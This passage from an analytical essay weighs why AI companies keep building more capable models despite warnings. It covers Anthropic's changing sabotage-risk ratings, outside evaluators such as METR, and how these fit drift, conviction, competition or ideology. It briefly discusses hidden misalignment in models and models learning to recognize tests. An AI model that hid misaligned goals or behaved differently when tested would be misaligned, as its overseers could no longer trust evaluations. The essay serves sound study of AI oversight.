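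| OpenAI, September | Paused training of its most capable models | Known from the company's own account |
| Anthropic, August | Had no plans to release Model 2, somewhat more capable than its best public model | Staff used it heavily, and the company called the practice standard |
| Anthropic, by November | Delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security | Known from the company's own account |

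These measures show that warnings do change plans, which counts against both drift and a purely commercial motive. OpenAI held back Astra because it could not rule out a danger, whereas the *Challenger* team required proof of danger before it would delay the launch.

But the overall pace had not fallen by October, when METR found Anthropic's models improving at about twice the earlier rate. Amodei had called for a slowdown only the month before, so the finding doesn't show that he failed to act on his own call. Halving Anthropic's rate of progress would only return it to roughly its level before October 2025, when Amodei was already speaking of a 25 percent chance of disaster.

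Events in August 2026 provided a limited test of the competition explanation. OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, and Anthropic wrote in its risk report that it was not slowing development broadly. If competition were all that stopped Anthropic from slowing down, it might have slowed a little in response. The test is weak because OpenAI had delayed a release and not its research, and Google and the Chinese developers were still competing. Anthropic's stated condition for a pause, that several leading developers in several countries stop too, was far from being met. A condition that demanding may never be met, in which case nobody would find out whether Anthropic meant the offer.

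Anthropic has gone furthest with outside evaluators. Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the evaluators had begun work by November. The terms of outside review have also improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing. For METR's assessment of research speed, Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data, and METR kept control of its methods and conclusions.

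Even so, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in that assessment, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The reason is plausible, but Sam McCandlish, who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers have to trust METR, and METR has to trust that Anthropic showed it what mattered, since the company could refuse individual requests. Oversight at Anthropic has grown stronger over the year, contrary to what one would expect from Barkett and colleagues' account, but it still depends on the company's permission.

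### Whether the accepted risk has moved

Anthropic has rated the danger from misaligned models at least three times. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called it "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026 Anthropic called it "very low but not negligible". In August the company raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

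Judged by how its level of concern changed, Anthropic was learning. Safety evidence made it more worried even as its models continued to cause no disaster, whereas a drifting organization should have become more relaxed. It also admitted that it was less confident in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests could no longer detect improvements in its models.

Anthropic released models and kept developing new ones when it assessed the risk as "very low", and it did not slow down broadly when it assessed the risk as "low". If a company's estimate of the danger rises and its plans stay much the same, the level of risk it accepts has risen too. This can happen without anyone deciding that "low" is acceptable, if nobody set "very low" as the limit in advance.

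The argument in the August report also relies on past experience. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This experience is evidence if the new models resemble the old ones, but it gets weaker as the models grow more capable, especially if they learn to recognize tests. Barkett and colleagues warn against treating earlier releases as proof. Anthropic comes closest to doing so here, although it also offers other evidence.

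Small risks rated this way can also add up to a large one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company issues a risk report every six months for ten years and that "very low" means a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in each period. The chance over the decade is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2 percent. If "low" means 1 percent, it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. Every report could truthfully describe a small risk while the combined risk came close to the odds that Amodei announces.

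Mowshowitz notes that the misalignment assessment covers only present models, and he would have liked a projection of the risks from future ones. Without it, the reports resemble the successive intervals at Alaska Airlines, each acceptable by comparison with the last. But Alaska's planners did not know the total risk. Anthropic's chief executive, who gives final approval to each report together with the official in charge of the safety policy, puts the total risk from AI at 25 percent. The company's policy does not require him to reconcile that estimate with the risk stated in the reports.

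### How the explanations score

The table below rates how well each explanation fits what the companies have done.

| Question | Drift | Conviction | Competition | Ideology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How safety rules loosen | Partly | Partly | Well | Partly |
| Whether uneventful releases lower the standard of proof | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Whether warnings change plans | Poorly | Well | Partly | Well |
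| Whether leaders would slow down if rivals did | Unclear | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |

Competition explains the companies' written rules better than it explains their responses to warnings. Three companies tied their safeguards to their rivals' conduct, and an Anthropic executive gave competition as a reason. But OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking abilities and, by its own account, paused training without waiting for every rival to do the same, even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

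The drift explanation fails where leaders announce a decision and give reasons for it. It fits the unnoticed lapses better, and it helps explain how a company can come to tolerate a higher risk rating without ever choosing a limit. Most of the evidence for drift comes from the one company that reports its own failures in detail. The companies' published rules and their leaders' essays contain hardly any.

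Conviction and ideology are hard to tell apart because the same evidence supports both. In response to danger, the companies have changed how fast they move, what they release and how open they are to evaluators, as people with considered beliefs would. None of the measures described here came close to ending a company's effort to build more powerful AI, which is also what one would expect from ideology. Telling the two apart would require seeing how the companies respond to a warning serious enough to call the whole effort into question. The insiders who want training to stop believe such a warning has already come.
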